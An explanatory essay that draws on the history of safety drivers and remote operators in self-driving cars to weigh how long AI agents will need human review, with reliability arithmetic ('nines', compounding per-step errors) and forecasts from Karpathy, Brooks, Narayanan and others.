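# Safety drivers and remote operators in self-driving cars as a guide to how long AI agents will need human review

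## How self-driving cars and AI agents are supervised

A self-driving car is a vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Both make mistakes, so people supervise them. Cars have mostly had someone in the vehicle ready to take the wheel. Agents are supervised through human review, in which a person checks, approves or corrects the agent's work before or after it takes effect.

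Self-driving cars have a longer record than AI agents. In 1986 a van at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh drove itself along a path in a park, but the public could not ride in a car with nobody at the wheel until around 2020, even though the demonstrations in between kept going well. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that he draws much of his intuition about the pace of AI from those five years. Anyone who compares AI agents to self-driving cars needs to know what the cars' supervisors did, because "supervised" can mean holding a steering wheel or answering a question from another city.

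### The early demonstrations

Carnegie Mellon's vehicle, the Navlab, was a converted Chevrolet van with a colour camera, a laser rangefinder and room for its computers and researchers. It drove on a narrow, winding asphalt path next to the campus. Thorpe and Kanade (1987) reported in *1986 Year End Report for Road Following at Carnegie Mellon* that it had driven itself "many tens of times" without running off the road or hitting an obstacle. It moved at 10 centimetres per second, which they called "a slow shuffle". The software assumed that there was one road in view, so at a fork it followed whichever branch looked bigger. Fallen leaves, snow or a sudden burst of sun could make its colour matching fail.

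The builders of the Navlab van assumed during development that its driving software would not succeed in every situation, so they gave people ways to overrule it. *NAVLAB* (Dowling, Guzikowski and colleagues, 1987) describes driver's controls that let a person override the computer, and an operator's console whose commands took priority over the driving software's.

The range of Carnegie Mellon's vehicles grew from 10 metres in 1986 to 5,000 kilometres in 1996, according to *Five CMU Navlabs* (Moravec, 1998). The best-known long run came in July 1995, when Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem took a minivan from Pittsburgh to San Diego. It steered itself for 2,797 of 2,849 miles, or 98.2% of the way, using equipment and software that cost under $20,000, according to *Back to the Future* (Crowe and Jochem, 2015). The minivan controlled only the steering, and the two men worked the throttle and brake,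 as *Navlab 5* (Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute) records. They also took the wheel when new asphalt had no lane markings, or when low sun and shadows interfered with the camera. In *Look, Ma, No Hands* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2015), Pomerleau recalled that the team had thought fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away, and said twenty years later that commercial vehicles were probably five or ten years off.

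Google started its self-driving project, which later became Waymo, in 2009. Its founders challenged the engineers to drive ten 100-mile routes in California with no human intervention. The team finished the first route by December 2009 and the last in mid-2010, according to Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020). The routes were hard, running over the Bay Area's bridges, through San Francisco and around the mountains at Lake Tahoe. Dmitri Dolgov, who worked on the project from the start and later became Waymo's chief technology officer, described them to the podcaster Lex Fridman in *Dmitri Dolgov* and said that about a dozen people did the work.

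Google's test cars carried a trained safety operator at the wheel and a software engineer in the passenger seat, according to eWeek's *Google Experimental Self-driving Cars Logged 140K Miles*. CBS News' *Robot Cars Invade Calif., on Orders From Google* reported 1,000 miles driven without intervention and 140,000 with occasional human control. Completing ten routes without intervention is weak evidence about how often a car fails. A car that failed on one such route in four would still complete ten in a row about 6% of the time, and more often if its engineers could restart a failed route.

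Two later drives were similar. In May 2012 a Google car passed Nevada's first driving test for autonomous vehicles. IEEE Spectrum's *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test* revealed that Google had chosen the route and set limits on the road and weather conditions, and that its engineers took control twice. In about 2014, a friend at the project gave Karpathy a ride around Palo Alto. He remembers it as perfect, and he came away thinking that the technology was very close. That same year, Fortune (2014) reported that Google was planning cars with no steering wheel or pedals but had to install them for California's public roads in case a person needed to take over.

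Dolgov attributes the long wait to the difference between doing something once with a prototype and engineering a product. A product team has to measure how often the system fails, reduce that rate and be confident in the result. The ten routes took about a year and a half and persuaded the team that the problem was solvable, but he said they gave only a glimpse of how complicated it was.

### Who supervises a car, and from where

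A safety driver sits in the vehicle, ready to take over when the automated system errs. Many of these takeovers count as disengagements, which California defines for test vehicles as switches from automated to manual driving because the system failed or safety required it. The number of disengagements therefore depends partly on the driver's judgment. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, notes that Google told its crews to take over whenever they had any doubt, so some takeovers were unnecessary.

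Safety driving is hard because a good system gives the driver very little to do. In its first years after the ten routes, Google worked on a system that would drive on freeways while the owner kept watch. Waymo (2016) recalled that people stopped paying attention, including one who turned round at 65 miles per hour to look for a laptop on the back seat. It also cited Virginia Tech research in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers roughly 145 to 230 metres in that time. Trained test drivers are paid to stay more alert than a commuting owner, but they face the same boredom. Around 2013, the project gave up on driver assistance and aimed for cars with no driver.

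A monitor in another seat, such as Google's engineer on the passenger side, can watch the software and warn the driver, and may be able to stop the car, but cannot easily steer it. An onlooker can't always tell from where someone sits whether they can control the car. On Waymo's first day of regular driverless operation in 2017, many of the cars had someone in the driver's seat who could not disengage the system. Dolgov said the company did not want to be all over YouTube and Twitter that day.

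The remaining supervisors are outside the vehicle. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes or accelerates, and so depends on the radio link at every moment. This is an old weakness. Dowling and colleagues listed freedom from "telemetry bottlenecks" and communication faults among the advantages of putting all of the Navlab's computers on board. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere sends advice, but the vehicle still drives itself. For example, a car that has stopped behind a parked lorry might send a request for permission to go around it.

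Remote assistance works only if the car can wait safely for a reply. The Navlab van already had a simple version of this ability. Every path it planned ended in a stop, so if no new path arrived, the van halted before reaching ground its sensors had not yet checked.

Karpathy was referring to these remote staff when he said of driverless cars that "we haven't actually removed the person". He thinks the companies have moved the person out of sight. He added that he did not know the specifics of Waymo's system, so his remark is poor evidence of how much its staff do. But the usual disengagement statistics do miss some of this human help. If a car asks for advice and keeps driving itself, nobody has switched it to manual control, so it doesn't count as a disengagement. A fleet could therefore have no disengagements and still rely on people every day.

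### The counterparts for agents

The agent's equivalent of a safety driver is a person who approves each step. A coding agent, for example, proposes to run a command or delete a file, then waits for approval. The comparison is loose because a car keeps going if its safety driver does nothing, whereas an agent stops if its approver does nothing. An approver therefore has no five-second deadline. But agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running set of measurements by an organisation that tests AI models, and they lose much of that advantage if they have to wait for a person at every step.

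Checking finished work is more common in offices, where an editor reads a draft before it goes out and a programmer reads new code before adding it to a product. The nearest match in self-driving cars is the monitor in the passenger seat, who also watches and judges without doing the work, but it is a poor match because nobody can review a left turn before it takes effect. A lot of an agent's work can stay in draft, where an error takes only time to fix. After release, an error can do real harm, as in Karpathy's example of a mistake in working software that leaks the Social Security numbers of millions of people.

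A reviewer may instead read only a sample, perhaps one customer-service reply in twenty, to judge the rest. Road supervision has no exact equivalent. Sampling is closer to engineers studying recordings of past drives than to remote driving, which corresponds to a person taking over the keyboard and finishing the agent's task by hand. Sampling can measure a failure rate, but it stops few failures. Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks and gets ten of them badly wrong. A reviewer who reads a random 5% of the work will find 0.5 failures on average, and about 60% of the time will find none.

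Finally, a person may answer only when the agent asks. This is the closest of the matches, because the agent keeps control of the task, as a car does when it receives remote assistance. The main difference is that a remote assistant looks at a street scene, while a person whom an agent consults after hours of work may have to read much of that work to understand the question. A more serious weakness, which both arrangements share, is that a system does not ask for help with a mistake it has not noticed.

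### Nines, units and time horizons

Engineers often describe reliability in nines. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so a system with failure rate *f* has −log₁₀ *f* nines.

| Nines | Success rate | Failure rate | Failures per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 99% | 1% | 100 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 1 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 0.001% | 0.1 |

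The last column depends on what counts as a task. An imaginary robotaxi might need a person's help at random, on average once every 10,000 miles. Its reliability per mile is then 99.99%, or four nines. If its trips average five miles, it needs help on about one trip in 2,000, which is 3.3 nines. If it covers 50,000 miles a year, it needs help about five times a year, and its chance of a year with no help is e⁻⁵, or less than 1%, well below the 90% that counts as one nine.

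Real reliability claims are often hard to interpret because they depend on the unit being counted. Carnegie Mellon's 1995 figure of 98.2% is nearly two nines (99%) if the unit is a mile of steering, but zero out of one if the unit is a cross-country trip without help. In *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver* (George and Dolgov, 2024), Dolgov remarked that current AI models give a great demo almost out of the box and that the really hard problems are in the remaining 0.0001%. That is one in a million, but he gave no unit, and a million trips involve far more driving than a million seconds. Patel, in his conversation with Karpathy, said that a human driver makes a mistake every 400,000 miles or every seven years. The two figures agree only for someone who drives about 57,000 miles a year, around four times the American average. An average driver would take about 30 years to cover 400,000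 miles.

The choice of unit is at least as open for agents, whose failure rate could be measured per step, per task, per hour or per year. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot recover from an error, will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To finish 99% of such tasks, it would need to get each step right about 99.99% of the time. Patel pointed out that a coding agent that erred only once in seven years' worth of human output would err far more often than once every seven years, because it produces code without a break.

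METR defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the agent completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. It measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent can run unattended. Both rates are below 90%. METR does not publish a 99% figure because an accurate one would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

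People who accept this history still disagree about what it implies for agents. One view is that human review will last many years, because each further nine of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) takes about as much work as the one before, which Karpathy calls the "march of nines". Another is that review will end sooner than it did for cars, because today's models start with general knowledge that driving software lacked, and because copying software is far cheaper than building vehicles. A third is that review will continue, but with a few people overseeing many agents and stepping in mainly when an agent requests help.

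## The case that human review of agents will last many years

People who expect human review to last many years mostly argue from reliability. Self-driving cars took decades to get from good demonstrations to driverless service because the last small fraction of failures took most of the effort, and these people expect the same of agents. Karpathy gave the best-known version in his October 2025 interview with Patel. He said a demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine of reliability, and "every single nine is the same amount of work." He said his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years, and he thinks more remain.

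In the same interview he forecast a "decade of agents", meaning it would take about ten years before an employer could use an agent much like an employee or an intern. He based this on the problems he saw in agents at the time, rather than calculating it from nines. They could not keep learning on the job and were poor at operating a computer, and he said these problems felt tractable but difficult. He had also spent about 15 years watching predictions about AI, many of which expected progress too soon, and his years in self-driving reinforced the estimate.

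### Equal work, equal time and many nines

The march of nines is easy to confuse with two other claims that a forecast of long review depends on:

- Equal work: each further nine takes about as much effort as the one before.
- Equal time: each further nine takes about as many years as the one before.
- Many nines: agents must become far more reliable before people can stop checking them.

The number of years until human review ends is roughly the number of nines of reliability still needed (going from 99% to 99.9% adds one), times the work per nine, divided by the work done per year. If every nine takes equal work, the work per nine is constant, but the wait still depends on how many nines remain and how much work is done each year.

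Suppose each additional nine of reliability requires the same amount of work, and that work would take two years at today's pace. If an agent needs three more nines and the pace never changes, review lasts six more years. If developers instead double the work they do each year, for example because they have more staff and computing power, review lasts about 2.4 more years. If the agent needs only one more nine, review lasts two more years even with no speed-up.

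The forecast that review will last many years depends on agents needing many nines of reliability and on each nine taking about as long to reach as the one before. Karpathy's slogan is that each nine takes the same amount of work, which doesn't have to mean the same amount of time. He argues separately that some software needs many nines, but his only support for equal time is his recollection of Tesla.

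### Why each nine could take equal work

Engineers usually fix the most common faults first, because those are the ones they see. The remaining faults are rarer, so the system has to be used more before engineers find them. The table shows an imaginary agent with three kinds of fault to fix for each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%.

| Improvement | Kinds of fault to fix | How often each occurs | Tasks for a 95% chance of seeing a given fault |
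|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 99% | 3 | 3 in 100 | 100 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 3 | 3 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 99.9% to 99.99% | 3 | 3 in 10,000 | 10,000 |

Fixing three faults might take about the same amount of work for each added nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example), but finding them takes ten times as many tasks as it did for the previous nine. The total work for each nine could therefore plausibly stay the same only if running the agent takes little work compared with repairing it.

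Jason Gorman, who trains programmers, makes the same claim about software in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* (2026). He writes that teams commonly take years to reach 90% and then mistakenly expect the last 10% to take a tenth as long. According to Gorman, people who have built high-integrity software know that going from 90% to 99% is as hard as reaching 90% was, and that going from 99% to 99.9% is as hard again. Like Karpathy, he is reporting experience and gives no measurements of effort.

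The work could also grow with each added nine of reliability, if there are more kinds of rare faults than common ones. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, expects something like this. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that an AI system in an open setting has a long tail of special cases that take decades to discover and fix. His driving examples include blizzards, tumbleweeds, plastic bags and sheets of styrofoam. People handle these with general abilities that have nothing to do with driving, and he argues that a system without such abilities needs training on every one. A system that did have them might handle thousands of rare cases at once, and people who expect a shorter period of review think today's models are starting to do this.

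Rare faults also make progress harder to measure. Alyssa Vance's essay *Humans are very reliable agents*, written when Google's driving project was thirteen years old, gives the example of MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits. The best models level off at around 99.9% accuracy. The test has only 10,000 images, so a model with 99.99% accuracy would make about one error, and because a handful of the images are ambiguous, nobody could tell whether the model or the image was at fault. Vance argues more broadly that such tests measure average performance, while a self-driving car has to match people's performance in the worst cases.

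### How errors compound over a long task

Long tasks require higher reliability at each step than short ones. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, errors occur independently, and any single error ruins the task, the agent completes a task of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
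| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

For a hundred-step task to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed about 99.99% of the time, which is the hundredth root of 0.99. A task ten times as long needs one more nine of reliability at each step to succeed equally often.

Nikhil Mungel, in a guest post for VentureBeat, applies this arithmetic to an office that runs ten ten-step workflows a day. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, about one workflow fails every day. At 99.9%, about one fails every ten days. He adds that real failures often share a cause, such as a login service outage. This clusters the errors, so more tasks finish without errors than the formula predicts.

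The formula also leaves out errors that are caught in time. Gorman accounts for them by combining the chance that the model makes no error with the chance that a check catches an error before it spreads. If the model gets 99% of steps right and checks catch 90% of its errors, 99.9% of steps are either right or have their error caught. To reach 99.99%, the checks must catch 99% of errors. Gorman expects checks that good to cost more than developers would gain from longer tasks. If the checker is a person, the high reliability depends on human review and is no argument for removing it.

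Companies could still need people to review agents' work as agents improve, because the chance of an error grows with the number of steps in a task. If a company assigns tasks with ten times as many steps whenever the error rate per step falls tenfold, a finished task is about as likely to contain an error as before.

### How many nines a job needs

Karpathy thinks the gap between demonstration and product is widest where failure has the worst consequences. He includes both driving and production software, because almost any mistake in software can open a security hole, and he called the possible harm from software "almost unbounded". He also thinks general software engineering is in some ways harder than driving, which is only one of the thousands of things people do.

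But Karpathy said that in many tasks and jobs, failure does not do this much harm. His example was "vibe coding", in which someone asks an AI for a program and pays little attention to the code. A private tool for sorting holiday photos is good enough if it works 90% or 99% of the time, provided the photos are backed up. So even on Karpathy's account, the argument for many years of human review applies to only some of what agents do.

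*What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an IEEE Spectrum article by a former senior safety adviser to the US road-safety regulator, argues that neither language models nor self-driving cars understand context, but that a language model may give you nonsense while a self-driving car can kill you. This contrast fits a chatbot better than an agent that can send payments or change a live database.

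Gorman writes that 99.9% reliability per step is far better than most software teams have ever achieved. This weakens the claim that agents need many nines of reliability, because a company that already accepts less from its programmers could accept less from an agent. Even so, Gorman suspects that the sweet spot for coding agents has "a human very much still in the loop". He takes the idea of a sweet spot from the software writer Steve McConnell, who uses it for the point where the cost of finding bugs balances the cost of fixing them later. Gorman's view is an informed guess, because he gives no figures for either cost.

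### How many years a nine takes

In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*, Brooks says that a robot technology needs ten or more years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time. He says each further nine, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, takes another ten years.

Brooks's pace of ten years per nine is much slower than the 1.7 to 2.5 years implied by Karpathy's recollection of Tesla. Suppose an agent is 99.9% reliable and its job requires 99.999%. It would need another three to five years at Tesla's pace and another twenty at Brooks's. Both estimates are rough. Karpathy said he wasn't sure whether the number of nines was two or three, and Brooks offers a rule of thumb from almost five decades in robotics.

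Brooks's rule may not apply to agents, because he wrote it about physical machines. Robots have to cope with real forces, the exact positions of objects and unpredictable people. He notes that ordinary software runs on a well-understood machine and tends to fail where it meets the outside world, such as a person or a network connection. Agents do much of their work at those points, on other people's websites and files. His reasons for expecting slow progress therefore partly apply to agents, but there is little basis for assuming the same ten years.

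Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has a reason to expect slow progress that also applies to software. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra summarises his idea in their piece *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Self-driving cars and travel-booking agents have to operate in real conditions before they encounter the failures their developers can learn from. The developers must wait for that data, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

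Hiring more engineers might not speed up the later nines of reliability, because someone has to run thousands of tasks to find a fault that occurs once in 10,000. Popular agents can get through that many very quickly, so the limit probably matters most in work where mistakes are serious and few people will volunteer to be the first to use an agent.

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies and describes speed limits at every stage between a new method and its use across the economy. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they expect slow effects even if AI capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because companies have to build products, workers have to learn them, and organisations and laws may have to change.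 They point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

On this view, review could outlast the technical need for it, for example because a law still requires a person's signature. But slow adoption does not necessarily mean long review. A hospital has no agent's work to check until it adopts an agent, and if it adopts late, the agent may need little checking. The essay is stronger evidence that agents will spread slowly than that people will review their work for many years.

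### How the forecasts have held up

Brooks has the clearest record, because on 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also tracks twenty forecasts that industry executives made about self-driving cars. The deadlines for eighteen had passed, and by his count none of those had come true.

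His own forecasts did better, though whether one of them was right depends on what counts as driverless. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the start of 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He does not accept that it is what people were promised, because remote staff still help the cars. His forecast was far too pessimistic about when cars would run with nobody in the driver's seat, but it still stands if the cars must also work without remote help.

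Brooks also predicted that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo was in five cities at the start of 2026 and had promised five more that year, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. He thought this unlikely. His general outlook has changed little, and he says he was slightly too optimistic overall. He credits coding assistants with real progress, which he attributes to developers limiting what the models can do.

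Karpathy's view of agents has changed much more. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reported that he thought coding agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" the month before. In February, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), he said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with "a number of asterisks". In The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, he described an agent that had built a video analysis dashboard in 30 minutes from a plain-English description, solving problems on its own. He said this would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

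In October 2025 he had said that agents "just don't work" and that fixing them would take about a decade. His quick reversal is a good reason to doubt his estimates of how many years things take. It has less bearing on his claim that each added nine of reliability takes equal work, because an agent that "basically works" may have only its first nine, and the march of nines is about the effort that comes after that.

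In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated the thesis of their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in the newsletter of the same name. With three colleagues, they examined Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The group pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that Google had not defined what counted as human intervention or said whether anyone had restarted or approved anything during the final run. They still accepted that the announcement added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks with little or no help. Kapoor and Narayanan's reservations are partly about reliability. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) noted that the two had co-written a paper urging developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

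Their guide says that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should count for much, so a new model is unlikely to change their minds. But Narayanan told Cotra what evidence would, according to *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*. He said that a general-purpose personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would be "a big shift", and that the most convincing evidence would be a real-world skill that developers had built mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client.

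## The case that agents will need review for less time than cars did

People who expect a shorter period of review mostly accept the history of self-driving cars but dispute that agents start from the same place or face the same costs. Patel put several of their arguments to Karpathy in the October 2025 interview, and Karpathy accepted more of them than his phrase "decade of agents" might suggest. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a decade "seems like an eternity". He found ten years less strange if Karpathy meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people at any economically valuable task. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how much an agent must be able to do, and people could stop checking a narrow agent long before a general one.

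### What general models already know

Patel argued that a large share of the decade spent developing self-driving cars went into basic perception and common sense. Engineers had to get a car to recognise what was in front of it and to handle somewhat unfamiliar situations, such as a person waving traffic along a road. Language and vision models now have much of that ability, so putting an agent into a new line of work should be like taking a present-day self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years.

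Karpathy said language models were still fallible, with many gaps to fill, and that he did not see "magical generalization completely out of the box". But he conceded that a special-purpose system may in one sense be harder to build, because its abilities don't come from a more general system that a company is already building at scale.

Waymo's recent experience supports both men. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company has moved from many small models to a few large ones, which improve with data and computing power much as language models do. It also uses vision-language models for scenes such as a police officer directing traffic with hand signals at a crash. But its cars still use lidar, radar and detailed maps, and a separate AI system checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic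 law. Waymo calls this checking layer non-negotiable. The company has a commercial reason to defend its expensive sensors, but the checking layer is harder to dismiss as evidence. Better general knowledge did not remove the need to check each decision, although software now does the checking.

The dates also limit Patel's argument. Karpathy's ride around Palo Alto in about 2014 went perfectly, so perception was already good enough for a demonstration, but the public waited about six more years for a car with nobody at the wheel. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered the industry since 2016, discussed the delay in *Self-Driving Cars*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast recorded in 2024. He wasn't certain of the cause, but he blamed rare situations, especially crash and fire scenes. A driver needs common sense at a fire scene, so today's models might have shortened the wait.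 Agents probably skip the years that cars spent reaching a good demonstration and an unknown part of the years that followed.

### Changing and copying software

Karpathy granted to Patel that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world" and said he would expect much faster adaptation. A company can change an agent and restore the previous version the same day if the change makes things worse. A robotaxi company can also send out new driving software, but it can't change its lidars or depots as quickly.

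Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told Patel a month before the Karpathy interview that robotics will scale faster than self-driving cars did. Levine has a financial interest in that prediction, but if he is right, agents that work with files rather than physical objects should scale even faster.

Developers get more done in a year when they can make changes faster, so each further nine of reliability takes less time to reach. Restoring an old version helps less than it seems to, because somebody first has to notice that something is wrong, and that is the reviewer's job. If an agent has been putting the wrong tax code on invoices since March, restoring the old version in June stops the errors but leaves three months of bad invoices.

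Adding an agent also costs less than adding a car. Patel pointed out that running another session of a model costs little once the developer has paid for training, while adding a robotaxi means building another car. Karpathy agreed, and had already said that Waymo ran very few cars because they were not economical.

Running many copies of an agent can reveal rare faults sooner. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 30,000 tasks. One agent doing 30 tasks a day would need almost three years to do that many, and a thousand copies would need a day. A thousand robotaxis could gather experience at a similar rate, but copying an agent is much cheaper than buying a car. But copies share their faults. If one copy misreads an odd invoice, the others will tend to make the same mistake, whereas a thousand clerks would make different mistakes and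 some would read it correctly.

The low price of agents' work could also shorten review without making agents more reliable. When an agent does a task for a few pence, paying a person to check it is nearly all of the cost, so a company has a reason to drop the check early.

### Cheap errors and rare expensive ones

Lee told The Cognitive Revolution that one obvious difference between language models and cars is that language models "don't kill anybody". A self-driving car has to be close to perfect before there is a product. A company can sell a language model for narrow jobs that it already does perfectly, or for jobs where a person checks the output. Only the narrow jobs support the case for ending review early, because the others still need a person to check the output. Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* similarly argues that driving software must meet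 much higher standards of dependability than language models in desktop and phone apps.

But an agent can harm millions of people without a crash, as in Karpathy's example of the leaked Social Security numbers. The IEEE Spectrum article on self-driving cars and AI risk argues that automation moved human error in road accidents from the driver to the programmer, whose mistakes are hidden and far harder to guard against. Coding agents make the same kind of mistake. A bad line of code may cause no problems for a year, and by then other programs depend on it.

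Even if most of an agent's errors are cheap, that can be a poor reason to stop checking its work, because one rare error can cause most of the loss. Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks and makes 100 mistakes. If 99 of them cost $10 each to fix and one costs $100,000, the 99 cheap mistakes add up to $990, about 1% of the total loss.

People may also forgive a machine less than a colleague. In October 2025 a Waymo car hit a well-loved cat, KitKat, and some people wanted the cars off the road. Semafor argued that a human driver would have caused much less outrage, and that driving astonishingly well by human standards is "not even remotely good enough". A company whose agent harms strangers could face the same double standard.

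Mistakes do little harm in private work that is easy to undo, so the case for ending review sooner holds there, and some people have already stopped reviewing such work. In a 2026 talk quoted by Dubach in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy described using the new coding agents over the December break: "I can't remember the last time I corrected it." His trust in the system grew over weeks until he was vibe coding. But he was describing trust, and a person who has stopped correcting code may also have stopped reading it. The Decoder reported that he wrote in January that people should "watch them like a hawk" when the code matters. *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) describes a programmer of almost four decades who stopped writing code by hand during the same period, but that is little evidence of who checks the code.

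### Time to stop, retry or ask

A car in traffic has to act within a fraction of a second, but an agent usually has more time. Patel assumed that a car must therefore run a small model, perhaps one with tens of millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), whereas an agent doing office work has time to run a far larger one. Karpathy thought this was roughly right, but he expected agents to face some time limits too once companies serve them to huge numbers of people, because computing power will be in demand.

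Spare time also lets an agent try again. If an agent fails 10% of the time, its failures are independent and a test catches every one, the chance that three attempts all fail is 0.1%, so retrying raises its reliability from one nine (90%) to three (99.9%). Independent failures and perfect tests are both hard to achieve. An agent that has misunderstood a request will probably misunderstand it again, and although programmers can write automatic tests for much of their code, no such test will detect that a letter to a client is tactless.

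An agent that is stuck could ask a person. Boris Tane has started a company on the idea that agents should respond first when a computer system breaks down and page a human only for something "genuinely novel". *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) reports that Tane doubts most teams will do this. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, regards agents as probably the most complex software people have ever built, and expects strange new incidents when companies put them in control of other systems. An agent also has limited time to wait for a person during a breakdown.

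Tane's plan depends on the agent recognising that a problem is new. According to The Decoder, Karpathy complained in January 2026 that coding agents made wrong assumptions and kept building on them without asking for clarification. Later models may ask more often, but having time to retry is a more reliable advantage, at least in work with good automatic tests, which includes a lot of programming.

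### Agents that help build agents

Mowshowitz thinks Karpathy leaves out the help that AI gives to AI research. He wrote that AI was already speeding up its own progress and would do so more as it improved, so it seemed "rather crazy" to expect the decade after 2025 to resemble the decade before. Karpathy said in the interview that programmers have always used computing tools, such as code editors, syntax highlighting and search engines, to build better ones. He saw AI as the next step in that series and expected no sudden jump. He had also found the models of little use in writing nanochat, his 8,000-line program for making a small chatbot. Mowshowitz accepted that experiences like this were some evidence for slower progress.

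The nanochat evidence soon went out of date. Karpathy estimated in The Decoder that agents did about 20% of his coding in November 2025 and about 80% in December. He now works on their successors himself. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic's team for pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), a Chinese news report.

AI agents can do much of the engineering work on their own software, whereas cars can't write their own driving software. The people who build self-driving cars do get help from AI, though. Waymo uses an AI "Critic" to find bad driving in the millions of miles its cars cover each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles, so its engineers can focus on the hardest cases.

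Faster engineering shortens the time spent on repairs, but not the time spent waiting for rare failures to turn up in use. Suppose adding another nine of reliability takes two years, one for repairs and one for waiting. If agents make the repairs ten times faster, it takes 1.1 years. It would take 0.2 years only if the waiting also became ten times shorter. Simulation can shorten the wait only for failures that somebody has thought to simulate. A coding agent, whose mistakes often show up in tests, probably has less waiting to do than an agent that settles insurance claims. Each new version of an agent also has rare failures of its own, so frequent replacement leaves reviewers with a shorter record to judge by.

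### Driving is one task among thousands

Karpathy replied to this optimism that agents have more to learn than cars did. Driving is one task, while software and office work involve thousands, and agents will do them in enormous quantities.

Patel's figure of one human driving mistake in about seven years is rough, but it helps show how mistakes add up as the amount of work grows. Seven years of full-time work is about 14,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 agents working round the clock at human speed would do that much work in 14 hours. If the agents made as few mistakes per hour as Patel's driver, the fleet would make about 12 a week. For the whole fleet to make only one mistake in seven years, each agent would have to be more than 4,000 times as reliable as that driver, which is between three and four more nines of reliability.

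Matching that fleet's output would take 4,380 full-time employees, who would also make 12 mistakes a week if they had the same error rate. An employer who can accept that rate from people can accept it from agents, since the useful output has grown along with the mistakes. The number of mistakes becomes a problem when a single one can outweigh years of good work, as a huge data leak might, or when the people who clean up afterwards can't keep pace.

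For much office work, an agent also has a far lower human standard to match than a car did. Vance roughly estimated that human drivers were about five orders of magnitude more reliable than a very good deep learning model of the time. The standard of seven years without a mistake comes from driving, and nobody expects a programmer to go that long without a bug.

The variety of tasks is a harder objection to answer. Cars had one set of rare situations to handle, whereas an office has different sets for invoices, contracts and complaints. On The Cognitive Revolution, Lee gave the example of a doctor. An AI could handle a routine visit with something like a checklist, but patients also need the doctor to spot the unusual case, perhaps by remembering a detail from a check-up two years earlier. He thinks people underestimate how different the hard cases are from the easy ones, as they did when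 they thought cars that could drive on freeways were nearly ready for cities.

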